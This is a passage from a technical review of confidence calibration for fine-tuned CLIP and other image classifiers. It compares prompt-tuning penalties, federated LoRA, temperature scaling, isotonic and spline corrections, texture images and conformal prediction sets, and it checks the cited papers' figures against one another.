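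The usual benchmark splits each dataset's classes into two halves, trains on a few pictures per class from one half, and tests each half against its own list of names, so no test image is scored against both trained and left-out classes. This hides the imbalance that Mai and colleagues found, because adding a constant to every logit on a list doesn't change the probabilities. Errors on the left-out half must therefore come from something else.

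### CoOp and KgCoOp

Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, ran this benchmark on 11 datasets with a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 16 training pictures per class. They first released the study in 2024. KgCoOp adds a penalty to CoOp that keeps the text vectors of the trained classes close to those from the handwritten prompt. The last row shows their own remedy, DOR (dynamic outlier regularisation). All figures are percentages:

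| Method | Accuracy, trained | ECE, trained | Accuracy, left-out | ECE, left-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.5 | 3.6 | 74.3 | 4.6 |
| CoOp | 83.0 | 3.1 | 61.7 | 14.6 |
| KgCoOp | 82.3 | 5.8 | 72.2 | 4.5 |
| CoOp with DOR | 83.2 | 2.7 | 72.0 | 6.5 |

CoOp stays well calibrated on the trained classes, but its ECE triples on the classes left out of fine-tuning. KgCoOp is calibrated worse on the trained classes than on the left-out ones. Reliability diagrams for Stanford Cars show that CoOp is overconfident on the left-out classes and KgCoOp is underconfident on the trained ones.

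#### The spread of the text vectors

Wang and colleagues trace both problems to the distances between text vectors. Training with cross-entropy raises the cosine between an image and its own class and lowers the cosines with all the others. Since the image vectors are frozen, this pushes the text vectors apart. All classes share the learned prompt, so the vectors of left-out classes spread out too, although no training image shows those classes. The highest logit then exceeds the others by more, which raises confidence.

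They measured the spread of the text vectors by averaging each vector's distance to its nearest neighbours. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, CoOp clearly increased the spread for both trained and left-out classes. Strengthening KgCoOp's penalty shrank the spread back towards that of the original CLIP. This is better evidence than a plain correlation because they changed the training and measured the effect on the spread.

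They also prove that, for two classes whose logits are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a larger standard deviation raises average confidence. Real logits are not independent draws, and the proof does not cover accuracy.

#### How much of the change is confidence?

In Wang and colleagues' averages, CoOp lowers accuracy on the left-out classes by 12.6 points, although their explanation is that it raises confidence on these classes while leaving accuracy nearly unchanged.

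The table gives a rough estimate of each effect, because mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. On the left-out classes, the original CLIP's mean confidence was therefore at least 69.7%, and CoOp's was at most 76.3%. Confidence rose by at most 6.6 points, about half as much as accuracy fell, so CoOp is overconfident on these classes mainly because it has become worse at recognising them. The spread of the text vectors may well explain the lost accuracy too, but if so, moving the vectors to the wrong places does as much harm as moving them apart.

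The explanation fits KgCoOp better. Wang and colleagues describe its confidence as anchored at the original level, though by the same calculation its mean confidence on the trained classes rose by at least 3.4 points. Accuracy rose by 12.8 points, so confidence did lag well behind.

### Holding other words in place

DOR puts the restriction on words that are not among the trained classes. Wang and colleagues take nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keep those whose meaning is close to the trained classes without being one of them. At each training step they draw a batch of $B$ nouns and add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

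$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \Bigl( 1 - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \cos(t'_b, t_b) \Bigr)$$

Here $t_b$ is the original CLIP's vector for a noun, and $t'_b$ is the vector for the same noun with the learned prompt. The vectors for the trained classes can move freely, while those for the rest of the vocabulary have to stay close to their original values.

With CoOp, DOR lowered ECE on the left-out classes from 14.6% to 6.5% without harming the trained ones. Accuracy on the left-out classes rose by 10.3 points, more than ECE fell. If both versions are overconfident throughout, mean confidence rose from 76.3% without DOR to 78.5% with it, so the improvement in ECE would come entirely from higher accuracy. This would be expected if lost accuracy was the main problem.

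Some of the nouns are names of the left-out classes, but the method does not depend on them, since removing them raised ECE only from 6.5% to 6.8%. Random nouns worked nearly as well as related ones. If the classes that will appear later are already known, using their names as the nouns can improve calibration further, and doing so reduced ECE to 4.3%.

Results with other tuning methods were more mixed. DOR lowered ECE on the left-out classes for all four standard methods in the study, but raised it on the trained classes for three of them, with the largest increase for DEPT (from 6.0% to 7.7%). DOR reduces the trade-off between the two groups but does not eliminate it.

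#### Correcting the temperature by distance

A temperature fitted on the trained classes does not reliably calibrate confidence on the left-out classes. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoOp had an ECE of 9.5% on left-out classes after temperature scaling. For MaPLe, which also adds trainable vectors on the image side, temperature scaling raised ECE on these classes from 5.8% to 7.3%.

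*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) proposes a temperature that varies with the distance between the predicted class's text vector and those of the trained classes. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, this lowered CoOp's ECE on left-out classes from 12.5% to 7.0% but raised KgCoOp's from 3.7% to 4.5%, presumably because KgCoOp had little overconfidence to correct. Distance from the trained classes may indicate a problem, but it does not measure how far a particular tuning method has distorted the text vectors.

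### Penalties on angles and margins

Two papers from 2026 add penalties during training that are meant to help both the classes used in fine-tuning and those left out. For each training picture, Sharifdeen and colleagues compute the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Their first penalty is lower when the average margin is large and the margins vary little between pictures. A second penalty keeps the mean and covariance of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so the vectors for individual classes can move as long as the overall arrangement stays similar.

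Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, work with angles between text vectors. For $N$ trained classes, their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k \ne j} \cos(t'_j, t'_k) + \frac{\lambda_2}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j^2,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the tuned and the original vector of class $j$. The middle term pushes each class away from its nearest neighbour, and the last term ties each class to its starting point.

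The table compares the remedies on ten datasets, for CoOp alone and averaged over nine tuning methods. The figures are ECE in percent:

| Remedy | CoOp, trained | CoOp, left-out | Nine methods, trained | Nine methods, left-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Temperature by distance | – | 7.1 | – | 4.7 |
| Margins and moments (Sharifdeen and colleagues) | 3.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
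| Angles (Ahamed and colleagues) | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

With the angular penalties, CoOp's ECE on the trained classes fell from 6.82% to 2.94%. This drop is less impressive because the 6.82% baseline is unusually high. Wang and colleagues had measured 3.1% for ordinary CoOp with the same CLIP network and the same number of images per class.

The two 2026 papers seem to rely on the same baseline runs, so they do not confirm each other on this point. Without ImageNet, the CoOp results that Sharifdeen and colleagues list by dataset average 81.54% accuracy and 6.82% ECE, exactly what Ahamed and colleagues report. In those runs, ECE is 25.7% on a dataset of photographs of different aircraft models, and the average ECE would be 4.7% without that dataset. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' results, the aircraft dataset accounts for more than half of the average improvement on the trained classes,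 while ECE got worse on five of the 11 datasets.

#### Underconfident or not?

Both papers describe prompt-tuned CLIP as underconfident on the trained classes, whereas Wang and colleagues found this for KgCoOp but not for CoOp. The aircraft result does not fit underconfidence well. CoOp's accuracy on the trained aircraft was 35.2%, so if its ECE of 25.7% came entirely from underconfidence, its mean confidence would have been only about 10%. On the left-out aircraft, its ECE (30.4%) was higher than its accuracy (24.8%), which is impossible without overconfidence. The same network was probably overconfident on the trained aircraft too.

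Ahamed and colleagues explain underconfidence by text vectors that crowd together. They derive a limit on the ratio between the probabilities of two classes whose text vectors are at an angle $\theta$:

$$\left| \log \frac{p_j}{p_k} \right| \le 2 \tau \sin(\theta / 2)$$

With $\tau = 100$ and an angle of 2 degrees between two class vectors, one class can be at most 33 times as probable as the other. At 10 degrees, the limit is about 37 million. Crowding can therefore force confidence down only when two vectors nearly coincide. Ahamed and colleagues also acknowledge that the relation between angles and ECE on the trained classes is weak across datasets.

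The evidence on left-out classes is stronger. The angular penalties cut CoOp's ECE on them by 7.9 points. If CoOp is overconfident on these classes throughout, 3.4 of those points came from higher accuracy and 4.5 from lower confidence. Ahamed and colleagues also tested each penalty separately with MaPLe. Tying the vectors to their starting points lowered ECE on left-out classes from 6.2% to 4.3%. Pushing the classes apart raised it to 6.8% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Most of the benefit for left-out classes thus comes from staying close to the original CLIP, as KgCoOp already did.

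Spreading the text vectors is not always harmful. *O-TPT* (2025) pushes them towards right angles to each other to improve calibration in test-time prompt tuning, which adapts the prompt during use without labelled images. The effect probably depends on whether the vectors still point towards the right images.

Some models also need little correction, which the averages don't show. SigLIP, a model related to CLIP, had an ECE of 3.2% on left-out classes before any tuning. Prompt tuning raised its average ECE to 4.3% without the angular penalties and to 3.7% with them.

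### Full fine-tuning with a slow-moving teacher

Full fine-tuning can disturb both encoders, which can also hurt calibration on classes included in fine-tuning when the images are in a new style. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and it became badly overconfident on sketches and other distribution-shifted images. They proposed a three-part remedy called CaRot.

CaRot replaces ordinary cross-entropy with the contrastive loss used to pretrain CLIP. Each training picture gets a caption made from its class name, and the network is trained to match pictures to captions, and captions to pictures, within each batch. A penalty, $\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert^2$, keeps the columns of the image encoder's last weight matrix $W$ close to perpendicular, so that the features do not all carry the same information.

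The third part is a teacher, a copy of the network whose weights are a slow-moving average of the network's weights during training. The network learns to match both the captions and the teacher's probabilities. These probabilities act as soft labels, but unlike the labels in label smoothing, they are softer for ambiguous pictures than for clear ones.

The table shows what the parts contribute. The shifted figures are averages over five test sets, all in percent:

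| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 68.3 | 5.7 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| Cross-entropy and teacher | 82.2 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 17.0 |
| Contrastive loss | 82.7 | 6.4 | 59.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrastive loss and teacher | 83.0 | 5.2 | 62.3 | 7.7 |
| CaRot (all three parts) | 83.1 | 4.7 | 62.6 | 7.9 |

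CaRot brings ECE on the shifted sets almost back to the level of the original CLIP and keeps the gain in accuracy on ImageNet. On the shifted sets, accuracy was 5 points higher than with cross-entropy and ECE was 14 points lower. Better accuracy explains only part of the drop in ECE, so the network must also have become much less confident.

Nearly all of the benefit under shift comes from combining the contrastive loss with the teacher. Either one alone leaves ECE at 17% or more. The penalty on $W$ helps a little on ImageNet but does not improve ECE on the shifted sets.

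That is awkward for the theory behind the method. Oh and colleagues prove an upper limit on calibration error under distribution shift. The limit includes the calibration error on ordinary images and the term $d / \sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. If some features are nearly redundant, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the limit is high, which is the reason for the penalty. But the theorem applies to features scaled to a variance of 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1 and the term is never smaller than $d$. Since the squared error being limited can never exceed 1 anyway, the theorem guarantees nothing about the result, though it may have suggested a useful design.

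When Oh and colleagues increased the strength of the teacher in steps from 0 to 2, ECE on the shifted sets fell from 18.0% to 7.8%. But on ordinary ImageNet pictures, ECE was lowest at a strength of 1 (3.9%) and rose to 6.3% at 2, probably because a strong teacher makes the network underconfident on them.

CaRot also worked well with a larger ViT-L/14, where ECE on the shifted sets fell from 20.4% to 7.4%. With a ResNet-50, it fell only from 28.0% to 17.1%, still well above the original network's 9.6%. All these tests use the ImageNet classes or subsets of them. The tuned CLIP can be given the name of a class it has not trained on, but the tests do not measure its confidence in such a class.

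### When the training data stay in many places

Hospitals that cannot pool their images can use federated learning. Each hospital, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own images, and a server averages the trained weights and sends them back for another round. Clients often have images of different classes, so every local copy trains with some classes missing or rare.

Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, simulated federated training with 100 clients on CIFAR-100. CoOp had an ECE of 1.9% and an accuracy of 77.9% when trained on all the images in one place, compared with an ECE of 9.3% and an accuracy of 72.4% in the federated version.

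Part of this increase may come from the measurement, because Singha and colleagues compute ECE for each client and then average the results. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so an even split would leave each client with about 100. At that size, chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 7%. The fivefold increase is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm from federated training. Computing ECE on all the clients' pooled predictions would help separate that harm from the effect of small samples.

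#### Prompt tuning against LoRA

Comparisons between federated methods are safer, since they share the same way of measuring. Singha and colleagues compared prompt tuning with methods that change the encoders themselves, including LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and VeRA. Without any calibration penalty, the results on CIFAR-100 were, in percent:

| Method | What it trains | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
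| PromptFL (federated CoOp) | Prompt | 72.4 | 9.3 |
| FedPHA | Prompt | 74.2 | 8.9 |
| VeRA | Encoder layers | 72.8 | 10.6 |
| LayerNorm tuning | Encoder layers | 81.3 | 7.4 |
| DoRA | Encoder layers | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| LoRA | Encoder layers | 83.7 | 6.7 |

LoRA is more accurate and better calibrated than any of the prompt-tuning methods. But among the four methods that change the encoders, the more accurate the method, the lower its ECE. Random variation also inflates ECE more for less accurate networks. LoRA's lower ECE may therefore mostly reflect its better accuracy.

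On five datasets with some classes held out of training, the difference in ECE nearly disappears. PromptFL had an ECE of 4.1%, LoRA 3.9% and DoRA 3.7%, although LoRA and DoRA were more than 3 points more accurate. VeRA and LayerNorm tuning did worse than PromptFL, at 5.6% and 5.2%. Changing the encoders therefore doesn't guarantee better confidence on a wider set of classes. Two of the more elaborate prompt-tuning methods did badly, including FedOTP, which had an accuracy of 29.5% and an ECE of 21.9%.

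Singha and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage in terms of the drift between federated and centralized training. Averaging the clients' weights produces a somewhat different model than training on pooled data would. In prompt tuning, this difference directly affects the text vectors, and therefore the gaps between logits. LoRA's small changes to the encoders may pass on less of it.

They prove that the probabilities of the two models differ by at most a multiple of the drift times how sensitive the logits are to it. This limit is lower for LoRA than for prompt tuning if the product is smaller for LoRA, which they do not show. A lower limit only means that the federated model stays close to the pooled one, which will not help if the pooled model is already overconfident on classes it has not seen.

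## Correcting confidence after fine-tuning

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a fine-tuned network's output probabilities without changing its weights. It takes little compute and usually works on new images from the same source. But it needs labelled images that the network has not trained on, and it can correct only the errors that appear on those images.

### Fitting and testing a temperature

Temperature scaling uses labelled images held out from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, one runs these images through the network, stores the logits and finds the temperature that minimises their negative log-likelihood. One then measures ECE and the Brier score on a third set. For their fine-tuned bird classifier, Guo and colleagues used 5,994 images for training, 2,897 for fitting the temperature and 2,897 for testing.

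The search is easy. With $\beta = 1/T$, the second derivative of the loss $\ell$ on one image is

$$\ell''(\beta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k^2 - \Bigl( \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k \Bigr)^2.$$

This is the variance of the logits under the classifier's probabilities, which is positive unless all the logits are equal. The loss curve therefore has at most one lowest point, as *VOLTA* (2026) also proves. If a fitted temperature gives a higher loss on the held-out images than $T = 1$, the fitting went wrong.

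Some researchers choose the temperature by ECE instead. In *Calibration Attention*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on held-out images. For a Swin on CIFAR-10, that temperature was 0.9, and ECE on the test images rose from 1.3% to 1.9%.

Ideally, the images used to fit the temperature should have no other use. If they also determine when fine-tuning stops, the chosen network will probably do slightly better on them than on new images, and the temperature will come out too low. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler and colleagues used the validation images of their medical datasets only for the correction. Guo and colleagues allow one validation set for both purposes, which saves images and probably does little harm if the set is used to choose only a few settings.

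### How many images it takes

Suppose a network gives every image the same confidence. The best temperature makes this confidence equal to the accuracy on the held-out images, so the remaining error is the sampling error of that accuracy, about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for accuracy $a$ and $n$ images. At 90% accuracy, this error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 images, 3 with 100, 1.3 with 500 and 0.4 with 5,000. Fitting the temperature on as few as 50 images would therefore improve the calibration of a network that is overconfident by 15 points, but would often worsen the calibration of one that is off by only 2.

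Real networks vary their confidence from image to image, but a test on a small transformer gives similar numbers. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports results for a small Swin on CIFAR-10, averaged over five random choices of the images used for fitting. ECE after temperature scaling was 1.1% with 5,000 images and 2.4% with 250. Two more flexible methods did about as well with 5,000 images, but their ECE was about 3.5% with 250, roughly a percentage point worse than temperature scaling. These results all come from a single trained network.

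How precisely the temperature must be set also depends on the network. Singha and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on their federated CLIP models. The original CLIP was best calibrated near 0.5 and much worse at higher values, whereas the versions tuned with LoRA and DoRA kept a low ECE over a wide range, so a rough temperature would be enough for them.

Images held out to fit a temperature can't be used for training, which is a problem when the target dataset is small. An alternative is to split the data into five parts, fine-tune five times with a different part left out each time, and fit one temperature to all the left-out predictions. The final network then trains on all the data and uses that temperature. Because it has 25% more training images than each of the other five networks, the temperature may be slightly too high. The extra computation is trivial for a linear probe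 but may not be for full fine-tuning.

### More flexible corrections

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to all classes and confidence levels. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and constant, so it can correct a network that assigns too little probability to foxes. But it can also change the predicted class. If the logits are 3.0 for "cat" and 2.9 for "fox", adding 0.2 to the fox logit changes the prediction from cat to fox. With 200 bird species and 2,897 held-out images, there are about 14 images per class for fitting each correction.

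Isotonic regression works on the probabilities instead of the logits. It sorts the held-out predictions by confidence and fits a step function from confidence to accuracy that never decreases. Suppose four groups of equal size, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 0.65, and images in those groups that the network had ranked by confidence now tie. If the most confident held-out predictions all happen to be right, every later prediction in that range gets a confidence of 100%.

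Spline calibration fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces instead of steps. This avoids the ties that steps create, but where there are few predictions, the curve depends on only a few images.

Guo and colleagues' two fine-tuned ResNets show what flexibility costs on datasets of moderate size (ECE in percent):

| Correction | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.19 | 4.30 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.85 | 2.35 |
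| Vector scaling | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| Matrix scaling | 21.13 | 10.50 |
| Histogram binning | 4.34 | 1.74 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.22 | 4.29 |

Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of the predictions in its bin, gave the best calibration on the car dataset. Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning and isotonic regression to each class separately, then rescaled the results to sum to one. This can change the predicted class, and it tended to lower accuracy. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, so it was mostly a noisier version of temperature scaling.

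A later version of isotonic regression fits one strictly increasing function to all classes, so the predicted class stays the same. Hekler and colleagues fitted this version, spline calibration and two temperature methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Isotonic regression and splines gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six networks. On the four medical datasets, however, the temperature methods were the most reliable. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods may not carry over from natural images. For breast ultrasound, a shortage of images is a simpler explanation. If a tenth of the 780 images were available for fitting, the sampling error alone would be about 4 percentage points at 85% accuracy. A shortage can't explain the result for the retina scans, which number more than 100,000.

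#### A temperature for each image

A network can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others at the same confidence level. Haolan Guo, Linwei Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, found this in a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet when they grouped images by margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. Images with a large margin tended to be more underconfident. Their method, SMART, uses a network with 49 parameters to turn each image's margin into a temperature. It doesn't change the predicted class, but it can change which images rank as most certain.

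The table gives their ECE on ImageNet, in percent, and how many numbers each method has to fit:

| Correction | Numbers to fit | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.65 | 5.05 | 5.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 2.17 | 3.91 | 3.60 |
| One temperature per class | 1,000 | 2.17 | 1.53 | 4.65 |
| Spline calibration | 13,000 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| SMART | 49 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

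Temperature scaling with a single temperature removes less than a quarter of Swin-B's calibration error and about a third of the ViT's. Hekler and colleagues also found that temperature scaling hardly improved their Swin's calibration, so the miscalibration of these transformers does not come only from the scale of their logits.

Much of SMART's advantage comes from minimising a smoothed version of ECE instead of fitting by likelihood. Fitting SMART to the ViT-B/16 by likelihood gave an ECE of 3.62%, against 3.73% for ordinary temperature scaling in the same comparison. Fitting a single temperature to the smoothed ECE gave 3.08%, and using both the margin and the smoothed ECE gave 0.48%.

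Haolan Guo and colleagues regard the likelihood as a flawed guide to calibration. In one run, ECE began to rise after 30 passes through the data while the likelihood kept improving. By pass 80, the loss had fallen 15% and ECE had risen 8% relative to its value at pass 30. This result can equally be an argument against ECE, since a small rise in a small ECE may be acceptable if the probabilities improve. Minimising ECE can also favour less informative confidence, which the Brier score would detect.

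They report that SMART remains effective with as few as 50 held-out images, although every method in the comparison struggled on the smallest held-out sets. Their results on sketches and corrupted pictures look impressive but are hard to interpret. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet-50's ECE on sketches from 22.3% to 2.1%, but the temperature was probably fitted on sketches, since one fitted on ordinary photographs could hardly have reduced the error that much.

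Liang and colleagues instead learn the temperature during training, from the vector that a ViT uses to summarise the image. On CIFAR-100, this lowered a ViT's ECE from 13.1% to 8.3%. Fitting an ordinary temperature afterwards on held-out images lowered it further, to 1.9%. A variant with a wider input overfitted and had an ECE of 11.6%. These ViTs misclassified 41% of CIFAR-100 images and 34% of CIFAR-10 images, so they poorly represent a well fine-tuned network.

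### Adding unrelated images

A correction fitted on one hospital's images will usually leave the network too confident at another hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ten corrections on their eight tasks and found that they could reduce this overconfidence by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images. They added about one texture image for every ten held-out images and gave each texture image a target of $1/K$ for every class.

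On the shifted test sets, corrections that used texture images did best, whatever the training loss. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent. It was at least as good as energy-based scaling, a method designed for distribution shift that sets a temperature for each image from the overall size of its logits. When all the methods used textures, they did not differ significantly. A further adjustment based on an image's distance from the training images helped on mammograms, did little on several tasks and made some corrections worse on tissue images. A mixture of isotonic regression and temperature scaling, the only method that could change predictions, tended to lower balanced accuracy.

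The derivative of the loss suggests why the textures need not resemble the target images. For a texture image it is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\beta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

The classifier's probabilities give higher logits more weight, so the first average is never below the second. Every texture image therefore pushes $\beta$ down and the temperature up. Because a single temperature applies to all images, a texture image can only push it up for all of them.

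The three-class network from earlier gives every image the logits 4, 0 and 0 in some order and is right 90% of the time. On ordinary images, the best temperature is 1.38, which brings confidence to 90%. If one texture is added for every ten ordinary images and the network gives textures the same logits, the best temperature rises to 1.66 and confidence falls to 85%. The higher temperature halves overconfidence from 10 points to 5 at a new hospital where accuracy is 80%, but it makes the network 5 points underconfident at the original hospital, where a temperature of 1.38 had calibrated it perfectly.

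Roschewitz and colleagues found this drawback on five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue images. They settled on 10% because, for most methods and tasks, no other share they tried was better on both ordinary and shifted images. Fine-tuned foundation models showed the same pattern, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best average over ordinary and shifted sets on six of the eight tasks. Temperature scaling with textures is a sensible choice for a classifier that will be used with new equipment, but a poor one otherwise.

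#### Special training losses

After post-hoc correction, none of the five training losses in the study was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Label smoothing and focal loss mostly change a network's overall confidence, which temperature scaling can do with less computation. Transformers behaved similarly in Liang and colleagues' study, where a ViT's ECE on CIFAR-100 ranged across seven losses from 3.0% to 13.1% before temperature scaling and from 2.2% to 3.5% after it.

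When there are no labelled images to spare, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Without any correction, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of eight tasks for networks trained from scratch and was the best calibrated on six for foundation models. It often worsened calibration on ordinary images, however.

### Averaging three models

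Roschewitz and colleagues also drew random groups of three trained models and averaged their probabilities. With every correction, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models.

Fitting a temperature for each model before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave lower ECE on the ordinary test images of five tasks.

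An example with two classes suggests why. Suppose three models each have 90% confidence on every image. Their averaged prediction has 90% confidence when they all agree and 63% when one disagrees. If one disagrees on 10% of ordinary images and 40% of shifted ones, the ensemble's mean confidence is 87% on ordinary images and 79% on shifted ones. The ensemble is therefore less confident on shifted images, even though each member's confidence stays at 90%. If the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images is 92%, a temperature fitted after averaging will raise its confidence to match, which also reverses some of the drop on shifted images.

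With ensembles, texture images no longer helped and often made calibration worse, even on the shifted retina, mammogram and tissue images, whether the correction came before or after averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues do not give a cause. Disagreement between the models may already have lowered confidence enough that the higher temperature made the ensembles underconfident. This is easiest to see when the correction comes first, because averaging then lowers confidence a second time. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy on the shifted sets would show whether the ensembles were underconfident.

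The study therefore recommends building an ensemble by fine-tuning several foundation models, correcting each with ordinary temperature scaling, and averaging their predictions. This gave the best results but triples the computation needed for each prediction.

### When correction makes things worse

Hekler and colleagues fitted their corrections on uncorrupted ImageNet images and tested them on corrupted ones. The corrections helped the current-generation networks at the two mildest levels of corruption but lost their effect at stronger levels. For EVA, every method worsened calibration at the two strongest levels. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at level 4 and 3.4 percentage points at level 5.

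EVA was underconfident on ordinary pictures, so the best temperature for them was below 1, which raised its confidence on all pictures. But the corruptions had already removed the underconfidence by lowering accuracy. The network in the earlier example had 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on clean pictures, and 74% accuracy and 71% confidence on blurred ones. If there are three classes and every picture in a set gets the same confidence, a temperature of 0.76 makes the network perfectly calibrated on clean pictures. On blurred pictures, the same temperature raises confidence from 71% to 80%, so the network goes from 3 points underconfident to 6 points overconfident.

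Corrections can also worsen calibration on images that have not been artificially corrupted. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs differ only moderately from the originals, every correction raised EVA's ECE. ConvNeXt's calibration improved a lot on ImageNet-V2 but worsened on the much harder ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and ViT improved on both sets, presumably because their corrections lowered confidence, which helps under shift even when the reduction is too small.

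More elaborate methods also lost their advantage as the corruption increased. At the strongest level, temperature scaling calibrated the ViT better than either isotonic regression or splines.

A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore risky if the images are expected to change. Users could leave the network uncorrected or add texture images to raise the temperature. Either way, they would have to accept some underconfidence on ordinary images. Nobody seems to have tested the second option on EVA. Even under severe shift, though, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones after correction.

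### Sets of classes instead of a probability

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, it gives each of $n$ held-out images a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the true class. It then sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new image's four classes have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

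The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, as long as the new images come from the same source as the held-out ones. A poor classifier gives larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over all images and does not apply to each class or set separately. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to choose between two diagnoses and permits 5% errors. It gets a single diagnosis for 60% of its images and both diagnoses for the rest. Sets with both diagnoses always include the right one, so all the errors fall among the single diagnoses, where the error rate can reach 8.3%. The hospital still needs a calibrated probability to know how far to trust a particular diagnosis.

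In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) tested 11 foundation models with linear probes. More accurate models gave smaller prediction sets. On ImageNet, the simple method's sets averaged 1.2 classes for the largest DINOv2 and 3.0 for CLIP. Coverage varied widely between classes, and for the worst class the largest DINOv2's sets contained the true label only 24% of the time.

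A second method, adaptive prediction sets, adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability is high enough. It covered the worst classes better than the simple method, but its sets averaged 4.1 classes for the largest DINOv2 and 9.5 for CLIP. They averaged 38.8 for a ViT trained with labels on ImageNet alone, although this model was slightly more accurate than CLIP. The simple method gave the ViT sets no larger than CLIP's, so the likely cause of its large adaptive sets is a long tail of small probabilities over many classes.

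Better calibration can make these adaptive sets larger. A temperature of 1.1 lowered the ECE of a medium-sized DINOv2 from 2.9% to 1.8%, but its adaptive sets grew from 7.5 to 10.5 classes, because when probabilities are flatter, it takes more classes to reach the required total. The simple method's sets stayed the same size.

Fillioux and colleagues also report that adaptive sets grew under distribution shift and so nearly kept their target coverage. However, their test reversed the usual setup. They trained each probe on a changed version of ImageNet, fitted the sets on ordinary ImageNet and tested on the changed version. The probe was therefore tested on the kind of images it was trained on, which probably makes the result look better than it would in the usual setup. Few-shot tuning gave clearer gains. On the kind of images it was tuned for, CoOp cut the average size of CLIP's adaptive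 sets from 7.0 classes to 2.9 over 11 datasets. On changed versions of ImageNet, the average fell only from 19.2 to 16.4.

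## Changing the fine-tuning itself

Post-hoc calibration does not change the weights of a fine-tuned network. If fine-tuning has given unfamiliar images almost the same features as familiar ones, temperature scaling cannot separate them again. Changing the training might prevent this, but it takes more work than fitting a temperature. The extra work is justified only if the result is better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling, and several studies of such changes leave out that comparison.

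### Losses that hold confidence down

Under cross-entropy, the logits of correctly classified training images can keep growing. Three common losses counteract this growth. Label smoothing softens the target, giving a share $\lambda$ to all $K$ classes, including the true one:

$$q_k = (1 - \lambda)\, y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the predictions' entropy $H(p)$ from the loss:

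$$\ell = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of $1 - p_y$:

$$\ell = -(1 - p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

Roschewitz and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ for every task because these values gave the best average calibration on ordinary images. For focal loss, they set $\gamma$ to 5 when the predicted probability of the true class was below 0.2, and to 3 otherwise.

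The table shows how these settings affect the confidence at which each loss is lowest, using three classes as an example. The middle column applies to a training image that the network has memorised. The last column applies to a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, of which 90% belong to the predicted class and 5% to each of the other two.

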